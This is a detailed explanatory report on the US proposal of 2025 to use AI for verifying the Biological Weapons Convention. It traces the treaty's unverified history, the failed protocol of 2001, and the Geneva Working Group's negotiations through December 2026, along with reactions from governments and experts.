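# Trump's 2025 proposal for an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention

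## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI ...". The Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has never had a verification system. In 2001 the United States ended the last attempt to negotiate one.

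Verification means using agreed procedures to gather and judge evidence on whether states comply with a treaty. International inspectors do this for nuclear and chemical weapons, but nobody does it for biological weapons, partly because of how the Convention defines what it bans.

### What the Convention bans, and what it offers instead of inspectors

The Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its core ban is in Article I, quoted on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' treaty page, *Biological Weapons Convention*. States parties (the countries bound by the treaty) may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment for using such agents.

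Article I bans biological agents according to their purpose and contains no list of forbidden germs. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. A vaccine company may keep anthrax in a freezer, but a ministry that grows the same strain by the tonne, with no peaceful reason for having so much, breaks the treaty. Richard Guthrie, who reports from the Convention's meetings in Geneva, writes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that many analysts say the treaty has had complete coverage for fifty years because it doesn't name particular technologies. But the rule also makes inspection hard, because a legal fermenter often differs from an illegal one only in what its owner intends to do with it. Nearly everything a weapons programme needs is dual use, meaning that the same equipment, materials and knowledge can serve peaceful or hostile ends.

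A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including an investigation of itself.

Since 1986, states parties have also had confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are yearly reports on their relevant laboratories and activities. CBW Events counted 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By 9 December 2025, that year's total had reached a record 117, but more than a third of the 189 states parties had sent nothing. Governments disagree about whether the reports are mandatory, many reports remain unpublished, and no international body checks them. States broadly accept that the reports contain too little detail for anyone to judge compliance.

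### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union showed that these arrangements could do little against a state determined to cheat. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official papers. In the years after signing, it built the largest known biological weapons programme in history, much of it under the cover of Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

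In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores into the air, and more than sixty people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They repeated that explanation when the United States raised the outbreak with Moscow the following year, and the United States had no inspectors to send. President Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992, after the Soviet collapse, that the military had caused the deaths. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

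Both sides of the later dispute over verification can cite this case. A huge programme survived for years under a treaty without inspections, which seems to support adding them. But the programme operated inside institutes and factories that looked ordinary from outside, so sceptics can fairly question what a visitor on a scheduled tour would have noticed.

### VEREX and the draft protocol

Serious study of verification began after the Cold War. In September 1991 the Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years at which states parties can take major decisions, appointed a group of government experts to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", leaving political questions to others. Diplomats nicknamed the group VEREX. It met four times in Geneva under the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth and reported its findings in September 1993 in the United Nations'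 *Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts to Identify and Examine Potential Verification Measures* (1993).

The experts had assessed 21 measures. Some can be carried out off-site, such as reading a country's scientific publications, watching sites by satellite, and collecting declarations of what each state has and does. Others put people or instruments inside a facility to interview staff, audit records, take samples, examine workers medically, or monitor a plant continuously. The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was breaking Article I, and that some could not by themselves distinguish forbidden work from permitted work at all. Combinations looked more promising, but the group tried only five, as illustrations, and warned that combining measures can compound their weaknesses as well as their strengths.

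The Netherlands and Canada had run a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had run another at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access they gave had not compromised commercial secrets. Two visits to willing hosts are weak evidence of how a hostile inspection would go, but they are relevant to the fear of industrial espionage, which returned strongly in 2001. The group also noted that many of the measures would require agreed lists of agents, which the Convention deliberately omits.

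The experts reached the modest conclusion that some of the measures would strengthen the Convention. On that basis, a special conference of states parties created the Ad Hoc Group in September 1994 to draft proposals for a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate, reprinted in Dando and Whitby (2025), covered "possible verification measures", which were to be reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. Reliability and unintrusiveness conflict, and the negotiators spent six and a half years, from 1995, trying to achieve both.

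By spring 2001 they had a 343-page draft full of bracketed disagreements. Tóth, who was chairing again, replaced it with a 218-page compromise, the "composite text". The fullest defence of that text came from three British academics who had followed the talks closely, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. As they describe it, the protocol would have worked in stages:

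- Every party would have to declare certain facilities and activities, with penalties or other pressure on those that failed to.
- A permanent secretariat would analyse the declarations and visit a random selection of the declared sites, infrequently, to keep the declarations honest.
- If something in a declaration looked wrong or missing, questions would go first by letter, then to a meeting, and in the last resort to a clarification visit.
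- If one party accused another of a breach, the organisation could investigate, either at the suspect facility or in the field, for example after a strange outbreak of disease.

The Convention itself contains almost no verification measures. Supporters of the proposed verification protocol wanted it to make a government considering cheating less sure that it could hide a weapons programme, though they did not expect a routine visit to uncover one.

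### The American rejection of 2001

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States would not support the draft protocol, "even with changes". The State Department's International Information Programs published the full speech in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001).

Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not verify anything. American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, well beyond what other countries would accept, and decided that even those would not yield "useful, accurate, or complete information". He blamed the negotiators' use of the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model. That convention works, he argued, because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants that inspectors can list and revisit.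 But almost any biological facility of some size could turn to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands". The protocol would therefore collect declarations from a nearly random set of facilities and send inspectors to a random sample of those, mostly in countries nobody suspected. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and did not think it would deter anyone.

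Mahley also feared that declarations and visits would expose the US biodefence programme, the most extensive of any country in the negotiations. He feared for company secrets too, since a competitor can learn something even from the layout of a production line. Honest firms would bear that risk even though a visit to a guilty site would have almost no chance of finding anything.

Some of Mahley's complaints were about other delegations. Several wanted to abolish export controls outside the protocol once it took effect. That would have ended the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which governments coordinate their controls on dual-use goods, and the United States refused outright. Others wanted to define terms in the Convention, which Mahley thought would narrow the ban. He also doubted that the Senate would ratify the protocol.

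Pearson and colleagues answered the speech section by section and described the decision as "a huge mistake" in the title of their paper. Their best argument is that Mahley judged the protocol by whether it could uncover illicit activity, while the 1994 mandate was only for measures to strengthen the Convention. They wrote that the fair comparison was with the Convention as it stood, which had patchy voluntary reports and no visits of any kind. On the burden for industry, they wrote that a typical developed country would declare only tens of facilities. Their figure is very different from Mahley's because he was counting every site that a weapons programme could use, while the protocol's designers were counting the sites they had singled out as most relevant.

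The academics also reviewed the American record, which was hard to reconcile with what Donald Mahley was now saying. In 1994 Mahley himself had said that all measures in a protocol "should be mandatory and legally binding", and his government had proposed short-notice on-site measures. In 1996 President Clinton called for on-site investigations and for the work to be finished by 1998. In July 1998 the United States joined 28 other countries in a paper endorsing declarations, visits and investigations. Mahley now said that Washington had thought the whole approach unsound since 1995, but it had said little to suggest this. By the academics' count, it had submitted 16 of more than 450 working papers.

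That record weakens the claim of consistency more than it weakens the technical case. The supporters showed that the protocol would have given governments more information than they had without it, and the American speech contains no good answer to that. But they did not show that it would have exposed another secret program like Biopreparat, and the VEREX experts had been careful not to promise that it would. Whether a partial system is worth its drawbacks is a political judgement, and in 2001 most of the negotiating governments thought it was. In the days before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the composite text as the basis for a deal.

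The talks collapsed that summer, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. They might have failed even without the American decision. Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who attended the last stages and later chaired other talks on the subject, recalled in 2024 that the delegations had still been far apart on many fundamental issues. Some observers think that a few states would have blocked any agreement that did not weaken export controls.

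### From refusal to a new working group

Mahley had promised that the United States would offer other ideas, but in December 2001 it instead tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and that year's Review Conference adjourned for a year without agreement. For most of the next two decades, the states parties met to discuss disease surveillance, laboratory safety and codes of conduct, and avoided verification.

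The Obama administration kept its Republican predecessor's position on the protocol. In December 2009 Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the states parties that the administration would not seek to revive the negotiations (Tauscher, 2009, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*). For reasons similar to Mahley's, she argued that a weapons programme could too easily be hidden inside legitimate work and that biology was moving too fast for a fixed legal text to keep up. She offered more openness instead of binding obligations. The United States would work towards publishing its own CBM reports, and it invited the next chairman of the meetings to tour its biodefence campus in Maryland.

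The US tone changed under President Biden, after the COVID-19 pandemic. On 19 November 2021, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan called for new measures to "enhance compliance" and an end to "all-or-nothing mindsets" (Sullivan 2021, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*). Three days later Bonnie Jenkins, who then held Tauscher's old post, told the states parties in Geneva that efforts to strengthen the Convention had been "treading water" for two decades. She proposed an expert working group to examine, among other things, ways to "enhance assurance of compliance". She said the group might build on past approaches, provided those approaches did not define its work (Jenkins 2021, *Remarks to the 2021 Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties*).

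Neither official used the word "verification". Guthrie, reporting from the meeting in the BioWeapons Prevention Project bulletin *The opening day of the 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021), called the speech a change in the American posture and added that it was unclear how far the change might go. That seems right, because the United States had agreed to discuss compliance again after avoiding the subject for twenty years but had not withdrawn any of its objections to a protocol.

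The Ninth Review Conference opened a year later, in November 2022. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, urged delegates to explore options for verification, a subject that UN News' *'Critical opportunity' to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022) described as deadlocked for 20 years. Three weeks of negotiation produced little of substance. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) describes the process as "consensus by deletion" combined with "consensus by deferral", because delegates struck out what they could not agree on and passed the big decisions to a new body.

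The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) sets out seven topics for the Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention. One is "compliance and verification", which had not been on the official agenda since 2001. The Working Group may recommend legally binding measures, but it must decide everything by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. It has fifteen meeting days a year, and the conference urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. The conference also left the Ad Hoc Group's 1994 mandate formally unchanged, so states that still supported the old protocol gave nothing up.

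The Working Group made slow progress. In December 2024 most delegations were ready to call a special conference to adopt two less contentious measures, one on scientific advice and one on technical cooperation. Russia blocked the plan on the second-to-last evening of the session by raising an objection about the group's mandate. The United States and 38 other countries signed a paper defending the plan.

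The diplomats steering the discussion concluded that governments agreed that something was needed on verification but agreed on few details. They proposed another forum, an open-ended working group on verification that would spend about 20 days a year examining concrete measures. The Convention's small secretariat estimated that running it would cost about $600,000, roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget. Meyer, who by then chaired the Working Group, gave the proposal the longest section of the draft he circulated in July 2025.

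When delegates debated the draft in Geneva that August, many supported the new forum. CBW Events' account of the session also shows how far discussion of verification had regressed since 2001. Delegates had no shared understanding of what verification would mean for this treaty. A few wanted to start from the VEREX report and the old protocol, while others preferred to start afresh. Some, including the delegations that had blocked consensus in recent years, insisted that the new forum should also work only by consensus. No official body had thoroughly examined the science of verifying the Convention since 1993. The session closed on 22 August 2025, a month before Trump's speech, with agreement only on a procedural report.

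## What Trump proposed and what the United States did next

Trump's announcement took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. He began speaking at 10:08 a.m., according to the official record (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025), and reached biological weapons a little over a third of the way through. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, called the announcement "an unexpected declaration".

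### The speech of 23 September 2025

After criticizing countries that were still buying Russian oil, Trump called on every nation to join the United States in ending the development of biological weapons "once and for all". He digressed to nuclear weapons, which he considered even worse, then explained why countries should act on biological weapons now. He said that "reckless experiments overseas" had caused "a devastating global pandemic" and that many countries were still doing "extremely risky research into bio-weapons and man-made pathogens". With the first claim, he alluded to the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which he presented as fact although it remains unproven. He then announced the AI verification system.

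Trump said he hoped that the UN could play "a constructive role". Earlier in the speech he had asked what the UN was for and complained that it wrote strongly worded letters and never followed them up (Roll Call, 2025). He also called the verification system one of the first projects for AI and a chance to see "how good it is", since people had told him that AI could be wonderful but also dangerous.

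The White House did not publish the text that Trump was reading, so identifying the words his officials had prepared is partly guesswork. A blogger who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years tried to do so from the video in *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench. The blogger thinks the call to end biological weapons, the lines about the pandemic and the announcement itself were on the teleprompter, because the sentences were fairly complex and Trump read them briskly in a flat voice. The nuclear aside and the closing thoughts about AI were looser and seem to be his own. If the blogger is right, Trump's staff had written the verification proposal beforehand, although that doesn't show how many of them had discussed it. The blogger also passes on an unconfirmed rumour from Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, pressed for the passage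 late in the drafting.

Trump did not say what the system would check, who would run it or who would supply the data. It could in principle examine governments' yearly reports, scientific papers, trade records or the insides of laboratories, and each would need different data.

Trump also did not say what legal basis the system would have. The Convention does not oblige a state to open its laboratories or hand over records, except when the UN Security Council is investigating a complaint. A system that needed more than public information would therefore depend on states cooperating voluntarily or on a new agreement. Trump spoke of enforcing the treaty, which goes further than verifying it, because enforcement is what governments do once they have evidence of a breach.

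Neither the White House nor the State Department followed the speech with a fact sheet or a concept paper. According to The Trench, the public heard nothing more about the project for over two months.

### The Geneva meetings of December 2025

A few days before the Working Group met again from 8 to 12 December, the American mission in Geneva briefed several governments on the president's idea. One attendee told The Trench that there was enough in it to keep people busy for a couple of years, but no substance or concrete vision. The United States did not submit a working paper on the proposal, which is how a government normally presents an idea to the other delegations.

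The delegates spent the week on a 29-page draft of the group's final report. The group's chairman, Frederico Meyer, took them through it paragraph by paragraph. By Friday evening they had reached page 21 and agreed on about half of the draft. This agreement was provisional, because any government may reopen a paragraph until everyone has accepted the whole draft.

The American delegation also had objections to the draft. At the 2022 Review Conference, the United States had argued for endorsing the Tianjin guidelines, which are named after a Chinese city and set out principles for scientists' codes of conduct. CBW Events reported that the delegation could not now accept a paragraph endorsing only those guidelines.

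The annual Meeting of States Parties was due to follow from 15 to 17 December, but it lasted only one day. Russia repeated its objections from the previous two years over how observers such as non-governmental organisations might take part. Without agreed rules of procedure, the meeting could not discuss anything of substance. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the session for consultations, which were meant to last 20 minutes but took 90. She then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, several in frustration, and none explicitly supported Russia. The meeting settled the dates for 2026 and closed that afternoon.

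### The American side event

The United States had booked a room for the lunch break that day, so its presentation went ahead outside the official meeting. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), presented AI as a possible aid to "implementation, verification, and enforcement" of the Convention. It listed three questions for discussion: "What exactly is AI?", how AI could help against biological threats, and what that would mean for efforts to strengthen the treaty.

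The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security. Officials of that rank rarely come to the Convention's meetings, and CBW Events took his presence as a sign of how much political attention the proposal was getting. The most detailed public account of his speech is in The Trench, which quotes it at some length, though its author had been sceptical of the proposal from the start.

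DiNanno began with the president's call to end biological weapons and with a line from Richard Nixon's 1969 statement renouncing them. He spoke of the pandemic as a probable result of "risky biological research", and of advances in science that made the Convention both more necessary and easier to support. About halfway through he turned to AI, which he said could strengthen implementation, enhance compliance and "possibly support eventual verification measures". He named these uses:

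- improving the yearly confidence-building reports;
- helping governments to gather the information for those reports and fill in the forms;
- flagging research that might be a cause for concern;
- supporting work inside each country, such as monitoring supply chains, detecting a biological attack early, and investigating who was responsible for one;
- screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies do not sell dangerous sequences to the wrong customers.

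Most of these are things that a government could do by itself or that would improve the existing reports. DiNanno acknowledged that AI also raised political, legal and technical problems that would need solving. He returned to verification in his last paragraph, without mentioning AI. He said governments needed "new thinking" about how to increase assurance of compliance and about which measures might lead to effective verification. He wanted them to take a practical approach and looked forward to more discussion.

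Officials from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), Health and Human Services, and Energy followed. They described current and possible uses of AI, including threat modelling, combining data from different sources to track a pandemic in real time, and designing drugs and vaccines. They hardly mentioned verification. The Energy Department's scientific adviser came closest to discussing trust, pointing out that somebody has to keep checking that AI tools are reliable because new ones will keep replacing old ones, and that much depends on the quality of the data that goes into them.

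A representative of a non-governmental organisation then asked how anyone would prepare an AI system for verification work, ensure that it was effective, and maintain confidence in it. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped all three questions, along with other substantive comments from the floor, and mostly repeated their earlier points. The panel handed out no background papers. The blogger found DiNanno's remarks on the State Department's website but could not find the other speakers' remarks on any government site.

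### The proposed forum on verification

The Working Group's draft report recommends an open-ended working group on verification, which delegates had debated in August 2025, before Trump's speech. The Working Group was never going to design a verification system itself. The Review Conference due in 2027 would have to create the new group, which would have about 80 days of meetings before the following Review Conference.

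Under the draft discussed in December 2025, the forum would develop "concrete" measures on compliance and verification, including legally binding ones if governments want them. The measures should build confidence that states are keeping to the treaty and help detect and deter cheating. Participants would also study the available methods and techniques, so a detailed American plan for AI would probably go to this forum if one appeared.

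The secretariat's $600,000 estimate covers a year of meetings but no extra staff. Nobody has yet estimated the cost of verification itself, which CBW Events expects to be far higher than the forum's.

By early 2026 the states parties broadly agreed that the forum should exist but disagreed about what it should discuss. Two of the disputes involved the United States.

### February 2026: which obligations to verify

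The Working Group met for an extra week from 9 to 13 February. On the second day, during a discussion of methods the forum might study, the United States proposed that the forum focus verification on Articles I and II of the Convention (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Article I bans biological weapons, and Article II requires states to destroy any they have or divert the materials to peaceful use.

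Many delegations resisted. Some wanted verification to cover Article X as well, in which states parties promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Governments that have trouble obtaining export licences care a great deal about that promise and tend to speak of verifying "all provisions of the Convention". Others pointed out that articles besides I and II also contain prohibitions. Article III, for example, bans giving biological weapons to anyone or helping anyone acquire them. The delegates left the paragraph open.

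They had spent the earlier part of that discussion on another phrase, "possible legally-binding measures", which Meyer had copied from the Working Group's 2022 mandate. Some delegations objected to "possible" because they thought a verification system could not work unless it was legally binding. Others thought voluntary measures could supplement a binding core. After several proposed amendments, a Dutch diplomat, Bastiaan Blaauw, consulted the delegations in the room and concluded that Meyer's original wording was still the best basis.

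By the end of the week, delegates had agreed at least informally on 75 per cent of the draft, up from about 60 per cent on Monday. These figures include text marked in yellow, which delegates had accepted in informal consultations but not yet in a formal session, so they are not directly comparable with December's figure of about half. Meyer warned that what remained "may be the most difficult parts".

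### August 2026: "legally-binding" again

Meyer held roughly monthly consultations through the spring and summer, and the group reconvened from 17 to 21 August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the only working paper on the opening day was from Iran, on attacks against peaceful medical and biological facilities.

At the start of the session, Meyer expected delegates to confirm the yellow text quickly, but several objected in the formal proceedings to paragraphs they had accepted informally. During the second reading of those paragraphs, the United States raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the verification section, but CBW Events gives no details. The United States had accepted the term in 2022, when it joined the consensus on the Working Group's mandate. Meyer ended the day early and told delegates to go home and consider whether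 they wanted "to be serious".

He then divided the open disputes among small groups that met behind closed doors, and assigned compliance and verification to the Netherlands. By Thursday the Dutch facilitator was reporting difficulties over what the new forum would discuss and whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding. On Friday the facilitator returned with a compromise list of subjects, which used wording about prohibitions from Article I, one of the two articles the United States had wanted the forum to concentrate on. Delegates accepted almost all of the list.

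The United States also disagreed with other delegations on matters that had little to do with verification. It proposed deleting the sentence on the Tianjin guidelines. It objected to letting donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union, pay into a planned fund for technical cooperation, while every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. It was the only delegation that did not join a consensus on how to mention geography and gender in the selection of scientific advisers. The United States and Iran both asked for more time to consider a proposal on confidence-building measures, and all the delegations accepted an updated version that afternoon.

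The daily reports from the February and August sessions mention no American intervention about the AI verification system.

At the close, the Convention's secretariat calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. The rest included old and bitter disputes over whether future bodies should take every decision by consensus, how much power the annual Meeting of States Parties should have, and what to say about economic sanctions. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, warned on his last working day in Geneva that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

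### September to December 2026

Trump spoke to the General Assembly again on 22 September 2026, for 37 minutes. The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) listed the main subjects as Iran, Ukraine, AI, the International Criminal Court, the drug wars, Venezuela, Cuba, Mexico and UN reform. The list does not include biological weapons, though such a summary could easily leave out a passing remark.

The Working Group opened its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates by video that AI and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. He also reminded them that the Convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

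The delegates have until 11 December to agree on the rest of the draft. If they fail, no government has to stand by the paragraphs it has already accepted. Even if they agree, the new forum cannot begin work until the Review Conference approves the report in 2027. The states parties are due to set the dates of that conference when they meet from 14 to 16 December. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another treaty would serve them better. The obvious candidate is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

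## How governments and experts read the proposal

Few people outside the US government commented on the speech. Those who did generally doubted that AI could verify the Convention by itself, but they disagreed about how much that mattered.

### The case for treating the speech as an opening

Lucas Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepted most of the technical objections to Trump's idea, including that AI alone would not fill a fifty-year-old gap in the treaty. He also noted that some specialists increasingly think true verification may be impossible. But in December 2025 he advised using the president's interest while it lasted instead of dissecting the technology. For decades, Fluegel wrote, American officials had answered other countries' appeals for binding verification with "tepid and ambiguous statements". Now a president had called for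 verification at the UN, Russia had praised him, and a Working Group on the subject already existed.

Fluegel wanted diplomats in Geneva to begin by citing Trump's words, in and outside meetings, to keep Washington engaged. They could then suggest projects that Trump had his own reasons to like. The United States could supply American AI tools to poorer countries for biomedical research and for preparing their confidence-building reports. This would help the United States meet its Article X obligation to cooperate, and would open export markets for American AI. The administration could present the result as American innovation, without seeming to submit to an international institution.

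Some governments want this kind of help. In August 2025 Bhutan told the Working Group that states fail to file reports mainly because they lack resources, and other delegations agreed, according to Guthrie (2025). One contributor to *Panellists Recommendations* (2026), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested counting computing power as Article X assistance.

Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* made a bolder version of the argument. It proposed that Washington and Moscow discuss biological weapons separately from the war in Ukraine, as rival powers have sometimes done with nuclear arms, and that they include China. Success might build goodwill for nuclear negotiations. But the article warned that Trump preferred quick wins, had insulted his audience in the speech announcing the AI system, and led a government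 that seemed to have lost much of the expertise it would need.

The December meetings gave diplomats little chance to follow Fluegel's advice. Meyer barred general statements in the Working Group to keep delegates focused on the text, and the annual meeting ended after a day. The United States has since made Article X a less promising place to start. In February 2026 it tried to keep the article out of verification, and in August it opposed letting outside donors pay into the planned cooperation fund. CBW Events thought the objection to donors looked like a change in US policy. The United States could still give AI tools directly to poorer countries, but it has not announced a programme to do so.

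### Support for AI as an aid to human verifiers

NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It welcomed Trump's decision to make biological weapons a concern for heads of state, but said that technology had to be "part of a broader strategy". It recommended four measures:

- better confidence-building reports;
- an international process for assessing how well each country complies, modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review a country's readiness for health emergencies;
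- a stronger secretariat for the Convention;
- regular reviews of new science.

None of these depends on AI, and the Working Group's draft already provided for scientific reviews and a larger secretariat. NTI also had its own project to promote. It had recently recommended using AI to spot signs of weapons work and was preparing a pilot.

James Revill, who heads the weapons of mass destruction programme at UNIDIR, wrote about verifying the convention before Trump made his proposal. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, first published in March 2024, he noted that investigators now had open-source methods and microbial forensics (tracing a germ's origins from its biology) that the negotiators of the 1990s had lacked. He also saw a gap between what was technically possible and what governments would accept.

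After the speech, Revill returned to the subject in an October 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on how AI can and cannot improve verification. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, wrote in a social media post that he had concluded that technology can make verification possible but cannot replace political cooperation and a lasting commitment to the ban. She agreed "100%" and said that a forthcoming report by King's and VERTIC, a group that specialises in treaty verification, had reached the same conclusion (Lentzos, 2025). Zanders, who writes The Trench, also places Glenn Cross among the commentators who took up the AI idea with some caution.

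These writers accept a role for AI on conditions that are mostly political. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, wrote that any system's legitimacy would depend on multilateral cooperation and international standards. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* predicted that governments would resist a system that seemed to put one country, such as the United States, or one company in control. Trump had promised, in the same sentence, American leadership and a system that "everyone can trust." Nobody in his administration has publicly explained how to reconcile the two.

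### The missing papers

Jean Pascal Zanders was sceptical from the start but waited until January 2026 to say so publicly. He reasoned that a real initiative would leave evidence, such as concept notes, a working paper for the December session, or an official's explanation of the thinking behind it. He found none before the American side event, which he attended to hear what it would add.

Zanders thought the choice of a side event was revealing. He could recall only three earlier appearances at the Convention's meetings by American officials as senior as DiNanno. John Bolton in 2001 and Hillary Clinton in 2011 spoke from the US delegation's seats, and Ellen Tauscher spoke from the dais in 2009. DiNanno instead presented the president's initiative at a lunchtime side event and said little about verification. Zanders concluded that the AI verification system "was not a concrete concept in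 the President's mind".

The side event is the weaker part of this evidence. Russia's procedural objections prevented any substantive debate that day, so DiNanno could not have presented the idea from the floor, although the United States had planned the side event before it knew that. The lack of papers is stronger evidence, and has become stronger with time. In December 2025, eleven weeks after the speech, officials could fairly have said that they had not had time to get several departments to agree on a text. But when the Working Group met the following August, nearly eleven months after the speech, the only paper available to delegates was Iran's.

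Zanders and Fluegel agreed on most of the facts. Fluegel also noticed that nothing had followed the speech, and took this as a reason for other governments to act quickly. Zanders thought Washington should explain what it meant.

### Distrust of international agreements

Some critics object to negotiating in this area at all. After American researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank in Washington, wrote about treaties to limit the use of AI in biology. He did not discuss Trump's speech, but parts of his argument apply to it.

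In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) argued that governments reach serious arms agreements when they share a fear, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. He said they must also agree that the danger needs a response and be few in number, because every extra participant makes agreement harder. He therefore considered the UN the wrong place to begin. He also warned that China might join talks to slow American progress, noting that in past talks on conventional arms it had proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

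Lewis wrote that ordinary industry uses so much of the same biological equipment that earlier proposals included possible restrictions on breweries, and that verifying from a distance is difficult without consent. His example was the American bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, which was based on satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the factory as a suspected biological weapons plant, but the American allegation concerned an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The example still shows that a government can make a serious mistake when it judges a dual-use site from outside.

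The Convention has many members and decides by consensus, so it is almost exactly the kind of forum Lewis distrusts. His suspicion of China applies less well to Trump's proposal, because biological weapons are already banned and a system to check compliance need not restrict anyone's use of AI.

Domestic opponents of international institutions also criticized Trump. The New American's *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* called the plan "startling" and at odds with his attack on "destructive globalism" in the same speech. Fluegel's suggestion to present the project as American innovation may have been aimed at such critics as much as at the president.

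### Russia, China and the UN

The quickest official praise came from Moscow. On 25 September 2025, two days after the speech, the Russian state news agency TASS asked the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, about the proposal at a briefing. "The initiative itself is brilliant," he replied, according to the agency's report, *US President Trump’s initiative to halt bioweapons development 'is brilliant' — Kremlin*. He said Russia was ready to take part in "this process of the global rejection of biological weapons", and that it would be better to document the initiative at an international level.

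Fluegel and Responsible Statecraft both treated Peskov's response as support for Trump's plan, but he mentioned neither AI nor verification in the remarks that TASS published. He welcomed an end to biological weapons, which Russia has been bound to give up since 1975, and asked for something in writing. His friendly tone was still unusual, because Moscow had spent years accusing the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, an allegation it never proved.

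Russia's diplomats did not become more accommodating. At the December session they spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether they wanted a better text or were trying to use up the time. A week before the August 2026 session, Russian and Iranian ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in several international forums, including the Convention. Guthrie had earlier remarked that some delegations once held up other work because verification was not on the agenda, and that it would be odd for them to block progress now that it was.

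In an arms control policy paper of 27 November 2025, China called for negotiations on "a legally binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism". The passage that Guthrie quotes does not refer to Trump's proposal, but it shows how far apart the two governments are, since the United States rejected a binding protocol in 2001.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called for verification without endorsing the American proposal. On 11 December 2025 she told the Working Group that the Convention needed "a credible verification mechanism capable of addressing today's threats". Her immediate concern was the draft report, and she warned that failure to agree on it that week could delay progress until 2028.

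Zanders described the wider response to Trump as silence. European and non-aligned governments had already said a lot about verification in general. The European Union, Germany and Switzerland submitted papers on it in December 2024, as did France with several co-sponsors. The Dutch and Mexican diplomats who steered the discussion had proposed in 2023 that any arrangement should be politically palatable, technologically feasible and financially viable, but the American proposal has so far addressed mainly the technology.

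Countries outside the Western alliances tend to ask whether a verification system would treat them fairly. In August 2026 India proposed that any verification arrangement apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". Kazakhstan has promoted an international agency for biological security, which could in principle run a shared system. An AI system controlled by the United States would satisfy neither country, and one that checked only for weapons would also disappoint governments that want verification to cover Article X.

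### Whether US policy changed

The United States had been willing to discuss compliance since 2021, so that willingness did not begin with Trump. But his promise to lead an effort to build a verification system departed from the earlier American position that verification would not work, which Donald Mahley had argued in 2001 and Tauscher in 2009. The promise was also more than an offhand remark, since nearly three months later DiNanno looked forward to "effective verification measures" in a prepared speech that the State Department published.

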